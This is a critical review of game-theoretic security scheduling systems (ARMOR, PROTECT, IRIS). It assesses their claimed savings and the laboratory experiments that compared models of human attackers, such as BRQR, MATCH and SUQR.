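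These comparisons all evaluate schedules against the same attacker model that the software optimized against. They show that ignoring the value of targets makes a schedule perform worse if the model is right, but they give no evidence that it is.

In another simulation, Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR with schedules like those the police had used before. The attacker watched for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. ARMOR did better on average because a simple pattern-finding method could exploit the police-style schedules. This comparison depends less on accurate payoffs, because an attacker can exploit a predictable checkpoint whatever their goal.

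Taylor and colleagues also tested the assumption that an attacker who is indifferent between targets chooses the one best for the police. With one to six dog teams, the defender's average payoff hardly changed when such attackers chose at random, or even chose the worst target for the police. In the two-target game, the defender's payoff falls from −0.8 to −2.1 when the attacker chooses at random and to −3.4 when the attacker chooses the worst target. The airport's ties were evidently among terminals that mattered about equally to the police. The test is good evidence against the danger of relying on favourable tie-breaks, but it does not cover an attacker whose payoffs the police have misjudged.

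A test of the payoffs is less convincing. Taylor and colleagues multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four, and the checkpoint policy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. But security game theory gives reason to expect this. When each team covers one place at a time and there is a single type of attacker, the best commitment keeps the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, so it depends largely on the attacker's values. In the two-target game, quadrupling both of the defender's losses leaves the best coverage of A at 0.6, whereas a small error in the attacker's payoffs is enough to move the attack from B to A. The attacker's payoffs most needed testing, because the police had to guess them. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the schedule.

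### Arrests, experts and mock attackers

The airport's checkpoints caught more people after ARMOR was deployed. Jain and colleagues report 4 drug offences in the 15 months before then and 30 in 2008. In January 2009, seven stops turned up firearms, including 16 handguns and several rifles in one vehicle.

These figures are weak evidence about the scheduling method. Taylor and colleagues note that a larger security budget had allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, and the checkpoints now moved during the day. More checkpoints would have caught more people under almost any schedule. The figures also compare total violations, not violations per vehicle stopped. The attacker in the model studies the checkpoints for weeks before choosing a road, unlike a driver carrying drugs.

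Senior airport police officers praised ARMOR, and a review by Israeli transport security specialists called it a key part of the airport's defences. Experts like these could probably spot an obvious flaw, but it is hard to see how they could tell a coverage probability of 0.5 from 0.4. Their approval therefore supports the general idea of weighted random patrols more than the particular weights.

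The Coast Guard also evaluated PROTECT by comparing its patrols in Boston before and after deployment, and a team of mock attackers studied the patrols from a terrorist's point of view. The mock attackers judged the patrols a stronger deterrent after PROTECT than before. Unlike any simulation of the game, they could react to the boats as they appeared on the water, but they were still imagining what a terrorist would think.

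In his slides, Tambe also credits PROTECT with a 350% increase in the defender's expected utility in Boston. Such percentages depend on where the analyst sets zero on the utility scale, which is arbitrary. If one policy scores 2 and another scores 9, the increase is 350%. Adding 100 to every payoff would leave the recommended patrols unchanged, but the same two policies would then score 102 and 109, an increase of about 7%.

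### Where the savings come from

Tambe lists savings of $30 million for ARMOR and $35 million for PROTECT, and a larger benefit for IRIS. The figures come from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that the Department of Homeland Security funds. CREATE had also helped pay for ARMOR, so these are not independent evaluations. *Centers of Excellence Landscape III* (von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues, 2022) gives the final estimates in 2017 dollars.

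| System | Cost | Median net benefit | Main source of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | $1.06 million | $29.0 million | Staff the airport is assumed not to need |
| PROTECT | $0.71 million | $35.5 million | Lower risk of a successful attack |
| IRIS | $1.75 million | $529.8 million | Better use of air marshals |

*Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019) estimates ARMOR's benefits. It assumes that ARMOR cut the number of teams the airport needed from four to two. At the police's pay rates, with a quarter of the work paid as overtime, this saves about $3.03 million a year. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000 a year. Over ten years the total is $31.8 million, or $30.7 million after costs.

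More than 95% of the benefit therefore comes from the assumption that ARMOR halved the staff required. Maya's sensitivity analysis varies the share of overtime, the years of use and the value of each seizure, but not the number of teams saved. The ten-year net benefit would be about $15.6 million if ARMOR saved one team and about $0.4 million if it saved none.

The halving resembles the simulation in which three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule outperformed six on a uniform one. If it came from there, the dollar figure depends on the game's assumptions, including a perfectly rational attacker. The figure is best read as an estimate of what the airport might have had to spend to get the same protection from a worse schedule. It is not a record of money the police stopped spending, since they ran more checkpoints after 2007.

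Maya classes PROTECT's $35.5 million as increased security at the same cost, so this figure, too, is not an ordinary saving. Its value depends on how many attacks would otherwise have succeeded. *Risk-Informed Benefit–Cost Analysis for Homeland Security R&D* (Thrift and von Winterfeldt, 2021) explains how CREATE made this kind of estimate for Coast Guard boats that protect ferries in New York, a task that PROTECT took on in 2013. Analysts scaled worldwide data on ferry attacks down to New York to estimate the chance of an attack, used models and expert judgement to estimate the chance that it would succeed, and used past attacks and passenger numbers to estimate deaths. They found the two probabilities the hardest to estimate.

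The uncertainty is large even by CREATE's own account. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019) estimates a combined median net benefit of $385 million for ten products that Coast Guard staff had selected, from $54 million at the 5th percentile to $877 million at the 95th. Maya cautions that the selection was not representative of the department's research. All 25 products that CREATE eventually studied had benefits greater than their costs.

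IRIS, which assigns air marshals to international flights, has by far the largest estimate. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020) examines IRIS and the airport patrols. It finds that analysts who assume rationality can value a relative improvement in security without knowing the absolute level. If this means that the government's spending on marshals reflects what their protection is worth, then even a modest percentage improvement is worth a great deal of money, and the estimate for IRIS depends on the value of the marshals themselves.

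### Whether air marshals deter anyone

Independent evidence of that value is weak. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of passenger screening, baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but none for the air marshals. GAO recommended that the TSA look for ways to assess the deterrent effect of its measures, starting with the marshals, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed. Eight years after the IRIS pilot began, the government still had no measure of the effect the schedules were supposed to maximize.

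Economic analysis from outside the programme is less favourable than CREATE's. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, estimated how much the marshals add to other defences, such as hardened cockpit doors, against a repeat of the September 11 attacks. They found that the service would be worth its cost only if more than two attacks a year would otherwise succeed. This finding is compatible with the claim that IRIS improved the schedules, but a better schedule would not make an ineffective measure worth half a billion dollars.

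Tambe says in his slides that IRIS outperformed an expert human scheduler over six months, and he cites testimony that GAO gave in July 2009. The testimony came three months before the pilot, so it could support at most a claim about tests before deployment. The air marshals ran their own evaluation and told Jain and colleagues that IRIS met their requirements, but did not release the details.

Other audits show that much of the problem lay outside the game. In 2016 GAO asked the service to give risk more weight when dividing marshals between domestic and international flights, and to document its reasons for choosing international destinations. Optimizing the schedule for a given set of flights does not help if those flights were poorly chosen. HSToday's *Federal Air Marshals Suffer from Scheduling Unpredictability, Sleep Deprivation* reports on a later GAO review, which found that the service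 prioritizes higher-risk flights, such as those on which a known or suspected terrorist has a ticket. Marshals may get as little as an hour's notice. These assignments may be sensible, but they respond to information about a particular passenger, whereas the game assumes an unknown attacker who is studying a fixed random policy.

### Which systems are still running

Public records do not establish whether any of the four systems is in use in 2025 or 2026. According to Maya, ARMOR's original version was in use from 2008 to 2013 and a commercial upgrade from 2014 to 2017. Tambe's slides list PROTECT from 2011 to 2017 and IRIS from 2009 with no end date. CREATE's *Transitioned Projects* describes ARMOR, PROTECT and GUARDS in the present tense, but the page is undated. It also says that GUARDS assists more than 400 airports, but that figure matches the number the TSA protects and does not show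 how many adopted the software.

CREATE's estimate of PROTECT's benefits counts six past years of use and four future ones. If the Coast Guard stopped using the system in 2017, it was not in use for most of those four future years.

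## First laboratory tests of optimal patrols

Researchers had almost no attacks to learn from, so they paid volunteers to play the attacker. In the standard experiment, a player sees eight gates, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport, and knows that guards stand at three of them. The screen shows what the player gains by attacking an unguarded gate and loses by attacking a guarded one. In most versions, it also shows the probability that each gate is guarded. The player then chooses one gate to attack.

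Pita (2012) explains in *The Human Element* that researchers used this airport because its patrols had the fewest constraints of any deployed system, which made it the simplest place to start. Researchers score a policy by the defender's expected payoff at the gate each player chose, averaged over the players. The score therefore doesn't depend on where the guards happened to stand in a particular round.

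### Allowing for near-best choices

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) used the experiment to test COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption). COBRA assumes that the attacker will accept any target whose expected value is within a margin ε of the best one. The defender picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those targets, without trying to guess which one the attacker will choose.

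In the two-target game, when A is covered with probability x, B is worth 10x − 6 more to the attacker than A. With ε at 1, the defender has to prepare for an attack on A until that difference reaches 1, which happens at x = 0.70. The COBRA policy therefore covers A with probability 0.70 and guarantees the defender −1.10, as long as the attacker never chooses a target worth a full point less than the best one. With ε at zero, the policy is the original equilibrium, which covers A with probability 0.60. Once ε reaches about 1.86, it becomes the maximin policy.

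In the experiment, 218 engineering students at the University of Southern California played 2,960 games. They each started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents a point, and took home $13.09 on average. Pita and colleagues used four payoff structures. They designed three so that small departures from the predicted response would hurt the defender, and the fourth was a zero-sum game. They set ε to 2.5, which put three or four of the eight gates within the margin.

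COBRA's advantage was largest in the payoff structure where departures from the predicted choice could hurt the defender most. Among students who saw the exact coverage, the equilibrium policy, computed by the algorithm then in use at the airport, earned the defender −2.19. The predicted payoff was 0.39, but only 12.5% of the students chose the predicted gate. The best version of COBRA earned −0.33, close to the predicted −0.30.

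Yang and colleagues later published the payoffs and coverage for this game, which show what went wrong. Under the equilibrium policy, six gates were worth between 1.3 and 1.4 points to the player, but the defender's result across those six ranged from 0.39 to −4.57. The other two gates had no guard and offered the player a certain gain of one point, with the defender losing 5 points at one of them.

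This is the tie from the two-target game on a larger scale, and the students broke it in a way that hurt the defender. Random error does not explain the defender's average of −2.19, since picking from all eight gates at random would have produced an average of about −1.5. For the average to fall to −2.19, more than a fifth of the students must have chosen one of the two gates that hurt the defender most, both of which had little or no coverage. The students seem to have been drawn to gates where they were unlikely to be caught, even when the prize was small.

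In the payoff structure where departures were least harmful, the equilibrium policy significantly outperformed COBRA and every other alternative among students who saw the exact coverage. Pita and colleagues then tested another setting of COBRA on 40 new students, and it scored −1.35, compared with −1.5 for the equilibrium policy. This is weaker evidence than the original comparisons because they chose the new setting after seeing the old one lose. In the zero-sum game, allowing for near-best choices made no difference because any mistake by the attacker helps the defender.

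### Players who have seen little

COBRA's other assumption concerns attackers who have not had much chance to watch. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them all as equally likely, and that they move away from this starting point slowly as evidence comes in. Pita and colleagues call this anchoring and write it as

x′ = α × (1/|X|) + (1 − α) × x

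where x is the true probability of a particular placement of the guards, |X| is the number of possible placements, and x′ is the probability the attacker believes. When α is zero, the attacker knows the true policy. When α is 1, the attacker thinks all 56 placements are equally likely, so every gate seems to have coverage of 37.5%.

A defender can exploit this. In the two-target game, an attacker with an α of 1 believes that a coin toss decides the guard's position. Target A then looks worth 2 and target B worth 1, so the attacker strikes A whatever the defender does. The defender's best reply is to keep the guard at A every night, for a payoff of 1. But if the attacker has been watching, the attacker strikes B and the defender gets −2.

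The students played with no observations, five, 20, or the exact coverage probabilities. Each observation listed the three gates guarded in one round. Students with no observations behaved much as the formula predicts. Against them, the defender's score rose with the assumed α in all four payoff structures, in one case from −1.46 at α = 0 to 0.70 at α = 1. The same 40 students' choices could be used to score every policy in this condition, because the students had no information about any of the policies.

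The results for fully informed students fit the theory less well. These students knew the coverage, so α should have been zero, but intermediate values did better in the three games that were not zero-sum. Pita and colleagues suggest this is because people have trouble reasoning about a policy that spreads guards evenly over many gates. Whatever the reason, α had become a second adjustable number that happened to improve the policy, rather than a measure of mistaken belief about coverage, and there is little reason to expect the same value to help in another game.

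Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, again tested players who saw only five past placements. They added anchoring to a policy based on quantal response, and some versions scored higher than the original policy in all four payoff structures. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the samples were small, with 33 players in one experiment and 19 and 18 in the two halves of the next.

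The most useful result came from a policy that failed. Pita and colleagues fitted the model's λ to the first group's choices and got values between 0.12 and 0.25, depending on α. At 0.12, an extra point of expected value makes a gate only 13% more likely to be attacked. A policy built on that estimate gave one valuable gate 15% coverage, down from 44% under an earlier policy with λ at 0.76. The gate was now worth more than 6 points to an attacker, easily the best choice available, and half of the 18 players attacked it.

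Those players did care about payoffs. The low λ probably arose because the first group had responded to the five placements they saw, which can differ a good deal from the true probabilities. Comparing choices with the true probabilities, as the model does, makes poorly informed people look careless. The strategy optimized against that model therefore did not defend against sensible choices, which the players then made.

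### Two models of human choice

In 2011, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced COBRA's fixed margin with models from research on human decisions. One was prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. It assumes that people feel losses more strongly than gains and overweight small probabilities. The value of attacking a target with coverage c becomes

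π(c) × V(penalty) + π(1 − c) × V(reward)

where V converts payoffs into felt value and π converts probabilities into decision weights. With the standard parameters, a loss of one point counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of one point, and a 5% chance counts as about 12%. The attacker then picks the target with the highest total.

For the two-target game, these parameters give coverage of about 0.603 for A, almost the same as the equilibrium. The policy still makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker, but in felt value instead of expected value. Changing what the attacker maximizes does nothing to protect the defender if the defender still assumes the attacker maximizes it perfectly. Yang and colleagues also tested a version with a margin of error like COBRA's.

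The other model was quantal response. The policy based on it, called BRQR (best response to quantal response), maximizes the defender's average payoff if attacks are distributed across the targets as the model predicts. Because the defender's payoff can have several local peaks, the software starts from 300 random policies, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best.

The next table compares the policies in the two-target game, with λ set to 1 for BRQR. The "predicted" column is the defender's payoff if the model behind each policy is right.

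| Policy | Coverage of A | Predicted | Perfect optimizer | Quantal response, λ = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.60 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −2.10 | −3.40 |
| Prospect theory | 0.603 | −0.81 | −0.81 | −2.07 | −3.37 |
| COBRA, ε = 1 | 0.70 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.42 | −2.30 |
| BRQR, λ = 1 | 0.76 | −1.34 | −1.28 | −1.34 | −1.64 |

BRQR gives the defender 0.76 more than the equilibrium does against people who choose noisily. Against a perfect optimizer, it gives the defender 0.48 less, −1.28 instead of −0.80. COBRA loses less than BRQR against a perfect optimizer, but its guarantee fails against quantal responders, 27% of whom attack A even though doing so gives them one point less.

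The maximin policy gives the defender −1.36 against any attacker, and BRQR with a correct model of these attackers improves on that by only 0.02. With two targets and one guard, a forecast of attackers' choices can help only a little. It can help more with eight gates, because a maximin defender has to put guards at gates that hardly anyone attacks.

### Ten policies in seven games

Yang and colleagues fitted λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. The students' choices in the COBRA experiment gave 0.76. For a second estimate, they recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to play 35 games each. Their choices gave 0.55. At 0.76, a gate worth one point more than another attracts about 2.1 times as many attacks, and at 0.55 about 1.7 times as many.

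The main experiment used new players from the same website. It compared ten policies in each of seven payoff structures, three of them from the earlier study. Every combination had at least 80 players, who all saw the exact coverage. They received 50 cents plus a cent per point, and learned their results only at the end.

In one of these games, the equilibrium policy made all eight gates worth about 1.65 points to the player. The policy was based on the assumption that players would attack gate 6, where the defender's expected payoff was 2.67, and 23% of them did. But 36% chose gate 8, which had almost no guards and a prize of only 2 points, and the defender's expected payoff there was −4.02. The published coverage and choices give the following averages for the game.

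| Policy | Coverage of gate 8 | Players choosing gate 8 | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 7% | 36% | −1.59 |
| Prospect theory, standard parameters | 28% | 2% | −0.76 |
| Maximin | 32% | 0% | −0.55 |
| COBRA | 11% | 20% | −0.38 |
| BRQR, λ = 0.76 | 18% | 6% | 0.21 |

The prospect-theory policy protected gate 8 but under-protected gate 1, which had a prize of 10, and 23% of players chose gate 1. Maximin covered that gate 74% of the time, although only 6% of players chose it. BRQR did best by putting moderate coverage on both gates.

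BRQR beat maximin in all seven games and the equilibrium policy in six, and each of these differences was statistically significant. It beat COBRA in five, although in one of those, one version of BRQR was significant only at the lenient 10% level. In the other two, including the game where COBRA had done so well with students, the difference was not significant. The simple prospect-theory policies did poorly even after Yang and colleagues searched 320,000 parameter combinations for the best fit. Adding a margin of error helped, and the version with that margin and the standard parameters came close to BRQR in three games.

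BRQR won because quantal response better predicted how the attacks would be distributed across the gates. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares of attacks, where zero is a perfect match, and found about 0.22 for quantal response and 0.76 for perfect rationality. Quantal response was no better at predicting which gate a person would choose. Under both models, the same gate is always the most likely target, and 67% of players chose a different one. The shares matter more than the single most likely choice when a patrol has to face many possible attackers.

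Quantal response also gives every mistake some probability, whereas COBRA assumes that attackers never make mistakes above a certain size. In one game, COBRA left a gate completely unguarded because the gate was worth only one point to an attacker. About 14% of players attacked it for the certain point, and the defender lost 6 points each time.

Yang and colleagues tried to capture this preference for safe gates by raising the predicted share of attacks at the least-guarded one. They tested the adjusted policy in four more games. In two of them, the defender had a lot to lose at BRQR's least-guarded gate. More than 10% of players attacked that gate under BRQR and none did under the adjusted policy, which scored significantly higher. In the other two games, where the defender had little to lose at BRQR's least-guarded gate, the policies performed about equally.

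The size of these advantages depends partly on how the researchers picked the games. Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 random payoff structures and discarded about three-quarters of them because the competing policies were too similar. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it exaggerates how much the choice of model matters in a typical game. Their selection was still broader than the earlier study's. They sorted the payoff structures into four groups, and the earlier study's three non-zero-sum games all fell into the same group.

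### From paid players to real attackers

The subjects in these experiments were engineering students, 81% of them men, or people paid small sums online, and terrorists may behave differently. Pita answers that psychological studies have repeatedly found terrorists to be normal, and that normal people have limited attention and make errors. This is a good reply to the claim that terrorists are too irrational to model, but it does not show that they make the same errors as these subjects, or make them as often.

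The online players spent about 42 seconds on each choice, averaging 28 minutes for 40 games. A tenth of a point was worth a tenth of a cent, so they had little reason to work out which of two similar gates was better. A group that plans an attack for months has more time and far more at stake, and might behave more like a perfect optimizer. The students, who could win or lose 15 times as much per point, had a higher λ than the online players, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

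The fitted values of λ are therefore a poor guide to any real attacker. They also depend on the game's scale of 1 to 10 points. Pita also objects that security agencies rarely have the data to estimate λ, and later developed MATCH, a method that relies less on λ.

Yang and colleagues accept that neither the setting nor the players match the real world. They suggest an agency could start cautiously, with parameters close to those that give the standard equilibrium, and adjust them over time. But their results suggest that a cautious defender should start nearer to maximin, because the equilibrium did worst when people departed from it.

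The preference for lightly guarded gates may carry over to terrorists better than any parameter, since it appeared among both students and online workers. Pita cites research indicating that terrorists tend to avoid risk when planning attacks. If so, a minor target with no guards could attract them even more than it attracted the players.

Showing players exact probabilities helped the researchers separate errors of choice from errors of observation. Real attackers make both, and the experiments with five observations suggest that it is easy to mistake one for the other when modeling their behavior. The researchers also set the attackers' payoffs themselves, so the defender's software always had the correct ones, whereas real agencies have to estimate them. The tests therefore measure what happens when people respond imperfectly to known incentives, but not what happens when the defender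 has misjudged what the attacker wants.

Every player also had to attack something, so the game's results cannot show whether any of these policies would deter an attack.

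## Predicting people or guarding against error

BRQR did best in the 2011 experiments, but it depends on a good estimate of λ. The alternative, robust optimization, is to choose a policy that limits losses over a range of possible responses instead of predicting one. Maximin is the most cautious version, and in 2012 some of COBRA's designers proposed a less cautious one. It beat BRQR so clearly that researchers began to ask whether modeling attackers' behaviour was worthwhile.

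### A limit on the defender's loss

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, called the new method MATCH. Like the standard equilibrium, it plans for an attacker who plays a best response, but it adds a limit on what the defender can lose if the attacker does something else:

Defender's loss ≤ β × attacker's loss

Each side's loss is its expected value at the attacker's best target minus its expected value at the target the attacker strikes. With β at 1, if the attacker loses half a point by mistake, the defender can lose at most half a point. The equilibrium of the two-target game violates this limit. At coverage of 0.6, an attacker who strikes A instead of B loses nothing, but the defender loses 2.6 points.

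When coverage of A is x and B is the attacker's best response, striking A instead lowers the attacker's payoff by (4x − 1) − (5 − 6x) = 10x − 6 and the defender's by (1 − 3x) − (11x − 10) = 11 − 14x. With β at 1, the rule requires 10x − 6 to be at least 11 − 14x, so x must be at least 17/24, or about 0.71. MATCH sets x at 17/24 because any further coverage of A would only lower the defender's payoff at B. The defender gets −1.125 if the attacker optimizes. If the attacker strikes A by mistake, both sides do about 1.08 worse.

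As β grows from zero, the policy moves from maximin toward the equilibrium. When β is zero, the attacker's mistakes are not allowed to reduce the defender's payoff, and coverage of A is 0.79. When β is 2, coverage of A is 0.68 and the defender gets −1.03 against an attacker who optimizes.

MATCH's policy here is almost the same as COBRA's with ε = 1, which covers A with probability 0.70. But COBRA doesn't protect against mistakes larger than ε, while MATCH limits the loss from mistakes of every size, and the limit rises gradually as the mistake gets bigger.

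MATCH does not predict how often people err, but it still needs the attacker's payoffs to calculate the attacker's loss. Its margin gives some protection if the defender has misjudged those payoffs. With coverage of 0.61, the attacker switches to A if an unguarded A is worth more than about 5.3 to them instead of the assumed 5. With MATCH's coverage, A would have to be worth more than 8.7 for the attacker to switch.

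### A hundred new games

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against BRQR in the eight-gate game, with 363 online players and 8,823 games. They kept β at 1 throughout. They began with four payoff structures from the 2011 study, where the two policies differed by at most 12.6 percentage points at any gate. MATCH did significantly better in two of the four, and the difference was not significant in the other two.

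They then generated 1,000 payoff structures in which the two sides' interests ranged from unrelated to almost directly opposed, and picked 100, some where the policies were nearly the same and some where they were very different. With λ at 0.75, MATCH did significantly better in 42 of the 100 and BRQR in 6. The other 52 showed no significant difference. Only 25 to 42 people played each structure, so the experiment probably missed real differences in some of those 52, but chance does not explain the split of 42 to 6.

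Pita and colleagues also used a standard goodness-of-fit test to check whether the players' choices could plausibly have come from the distribution that quantal response predicted. The test rejected the prediction in 83 of the 100 structures, including 40 of the 42 that MATCH won, as one would expect if BRQR lost because its model was wrong. But even a roughly correct model did not give BRQR a clear advantage. In the 17 structures where the model passed, BRQR won 3, MATCH won 2, and 12 were draws.

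Pita and colleagues fitted λ to players' choices in each of 15 structures that MATCH had won and got values from 0.01 to 1.39, so the problem was probably not just that 0.75 was the wrong λ. At 1.39, one more point of expected value makes a gate four times as likely to be attacked, while at 0.01 it makes the gate only 1% more likely to be attacked. The players all came from the same website and faced the same eight gates, so it is hard to interpret λ as a measure of how careful they were. More likely, the fitted λ was compensating for errors in using expected value to predict choices in each structure.

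Another 41 people played the 15 structures with BRQR using the refitted values. MATCH won 8 and the other 7 were draws. The comparison was biased towards MATCH, which had won all 15 the first time, so the score alone is not decisive. A more serious problem for the quantal model is that the test again rejected its predictions, this time in all 15 structures, even though each λ was fitted to choices in that same structure.

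### Coverage, reward and penalty as separate weights

The quantal model assumes that people choose noisily and that they judge targets by expected value. In a short paper on the dispute, *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013) suggested that only the second assumption was wrong. Few players are likely to calculate the expected values of eight gates before choosing one.

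Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced expected value with a weighted sum of the numbers on the player's screen. The result is subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. The probability of an attack on target i is

q(i) = exp(w₁·c(i) + w₂·R(i) + w₃·P(i)) / Σ exp(w₁·c(k) + w₂·R(k) + w₃·P(k))

where c is the coverage probability, R is the attacker's reward and P is the attacker's penalty (a negative number). They fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people in ten of the earlier games and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty.

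If the defender raises a gate's coverage by ten percentage points, the exponent falls by 0.985, and attacks on that gate fall by about 63% relative to attacks on any other gate. The reward there would have to rise by about 2.7 points to offset this. The effect does not depend on the size of the gate's payoffs, whereas under quantal response the same increase in coverage has little effect when the payoffs are small and a large effect when they are large.

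The models' predictions differ most for targets with small rewards and little protection. A gate with a reward of 2, a penalty of −2 and 10% coverage has the same expected value for an attacker, 1.6, as a gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of −8 and 40% coverage. Quantal response therefore predicts equal numbers of attacks on the two gates, while SUQR predicts about five times as many on the lightly guarded one. Students and online players had shown this preference in the earlier experiments.

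Adding a probability to a payoff makes little sense as a rule for rational choice. Nguyen and colleagues defend it as a description of simple heuristics, and point to research in other fields where weighted sums predict people's judgments well. In the 100 games from the MATCH study, SUQR passed the goodness-of-fit test in only 51%, but quantal response with λ at 0.76 passed in just 8%. Adding weights for the defender's payoffs, which players could also see, reduced SUQR's pass rate to 44%.

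The two-target game shows how the policies compare when different models of the attacker are right. The SUQR column uses the weights from the eight-gate game only for illustration.

| Policy | Coverage of A | Perfect optimizer | Quantal response, λ = 1 | SUQR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.60 | −0.80 | −2.10 | −1.39 | −3.40 |
| Optimal against SUQR | 0.67 | −1.01 | −1.55 | −1.12 | −2.63 |
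| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.71 | −1.13 | −1.40 | −1.16 | −2.21 |
| BRQR, λ = 1 | 0.76 | −1.28 | −1.34 | −1.28 | −1.64 |
| Maximin | 0.79 | −1.36 | −1.36 | −1.36 | −1.36 |

MATCH comes within 0.06 of the best policy against both kinds of noisy attacker, though it is not the best in any column. The policy built on SUQR does 0.04 better than MATCH if SUQR is right but 0.15 worse if people respond to expected value with λ at 1, so a defender should prefer it only with good evidence for SUQR.

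### The rematch

In the new study, 547 people played 11,102 games. Nguyen and colleagues first compared the policy built on SUQR with MATCH in 22 payoff structures, with at least 45 online players in each. They picked structures where the candidate policies differed. The SUQR policy did significantly better in 13 structures and MATCH in 1, with no significant difference in the other 8.

They then built some of the same information about people into MATCH. One new version measured the attacker's loss by SUQR's weighted sum instead of expected value. Another kept expected value but set β to whichever of 100 values SUQR predicted would work best. A third made both changes.

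| Version of MATCH | SUQR policy better | MATCH better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, β = 1 | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Loss measured by weighted sum | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| β chosen using SUQR | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Both changes | 5 | 3 | 14 |

With both changes, MATCH did almost as well as the SUQR policy. Most of the SUQR policy's lead therefore came from a better model of what attracts people to a target, which a robust method can also use. Nguyen and colleagues still prefer the SUQR policy because it won more often and because searching for β takes a lot of computation in large games. Both reasons are fair, but 5 wins to 3 is weak evidence that optimizing against a prediction is better than limiting the damage when the prediction fails.

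Later work combined the approaches. *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* builds uncertainty intervals into the behavioural model because limited data leave the defender unsure of the attacker's behaviour.

### Intelligence experts and larger games

Online players may be poor stand-ins for professional attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues recruited 27 security experts, all current or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. The experts played the same 22 payoff structures. The SUQR policy kept the weights from the online players, as it would have to for a new kind of attacker with no data.

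The experts played only slightly better than the online players. Their choices gave a λ of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online players in the same structures. Each additional point of expected value made experts about 2.5 times as likely to attack a gate, and online players about 2.2 times as likely. Experts had the higher average payoff in 34 of 44 games, significantly so in only 9, while online players did significantly better in 1.

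A policy designed for perfect optimizers also did poorly against the experts. The SUQR policy had a better average in all 22 structures, and the difference was significant in 19. This is the best laboratory evidence that amateurs aren't the only people who make these mistakes, but it is limited because the experts were only playing a short online game.

The SUQR policy's advantage over MATCH mostly disappeared. It did significantly better in 6 structures and MATCH in 3, with no significant difference in the other 13. This test had fewer players, which makes significant results less likely and explains part of the change from the earlier 13-to-1 result. But the SUQR policy also had the higher average in only 11 of the 22 structures, compared with 16 among online players. Its weights were fitted to one population and lost much of their value in another, a problem MATCH avoids because it has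 no fitted weights.

The same thing happened in a larger game with 24 targets and 9 guards. With its old weights, the SUQR policy did significantly better than MATCH in 8 structures and worse in 3. Nguyen and colleagues then refitted the weights to 388 choices from the larger game and repeated the comparison. The SUQR policy now did better in 11 structures and worse in 1.

| Players | Coverage | Reward | Penalty | Effect of ten more points of coverage |
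|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 63% fewer attacks |
| Experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 67% fewer |
| Online, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 78% fewer |

Nguyen and colleagues stress that the order of the weights stayed the same, with coverage first, then reward, then penalty. But coverage is a fraction between 0 and 1 while the payoffs run up to 10 points, so the size of the coverage weight alone shows little about what people care about. The relative weights also changed, with a point of penalty counting for about 40% as much as a point of reward among the original players and about 65% as much among the experts. Nobody tested the experts' own weights, because the researchers had too little access to the experts.

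The choice between these approaches depends largely on whether the defender has data from the people the policy will face. A transit agency that catches fare evaders every day can collect a few hundred choices and refit the model. The Coast Guard in Boston could not collect such data, and the results with experts suggest that weights fitted to other people's choices would have given it little advantage over MATCH.

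### Accurate predictions and poor patrols

Both sides of this dispute assumed that better predictions would help produce better patrols. *Beware the Soothsayer* (Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) tested that assumption by measuring how often models with smaller prediction errors also produced policies with higher payoffs. It counted a case as a success when the correlation between error and payoff was stronger than 0.7 in the right direction.

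In the data from the 24-target game, the model with the smaller maximum error at any target also had the better policy 91% of the time. The model with the smaller average error had the better policy 85% of the time. This comparison included only quantal response and SUQR.

The result was very different in a new game where players crossed a road network. Each player chose a route to one of three destinations, worth 3, 5 and 8 points, and earned nothing if a guard was on the route. Ford and colleagues used 15 networks and kept data from 394 players. They compared quantal response, SUQR and versions of SUQR that also included route features such as length. The success rate was between 22% and 24%, depending on the measure of error. An agency that chose the model that was most accurate on past data could easily have deployed a poor policy.

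Each model was fitted to only about 33 choices, but prediction errors had mostly stopped falling at that sample size. Ford and colleagues found a better explanation in the policy that players faced in the training data. The first training set came from a maximin policy, which made many routes equally good. In 11 of the 15 networks, it left players only three distinct combinations of risk and reward, one for each destination. Choices among such similar routes give little information about how people trade risk against reward. A second set came from a more uneven policy, with 86 distinct combinations across the networks instead of 50. Training on that set doubled the success rate with about the same number of players. Two training sets are not many, but there is a theoretical reason to expect this result.

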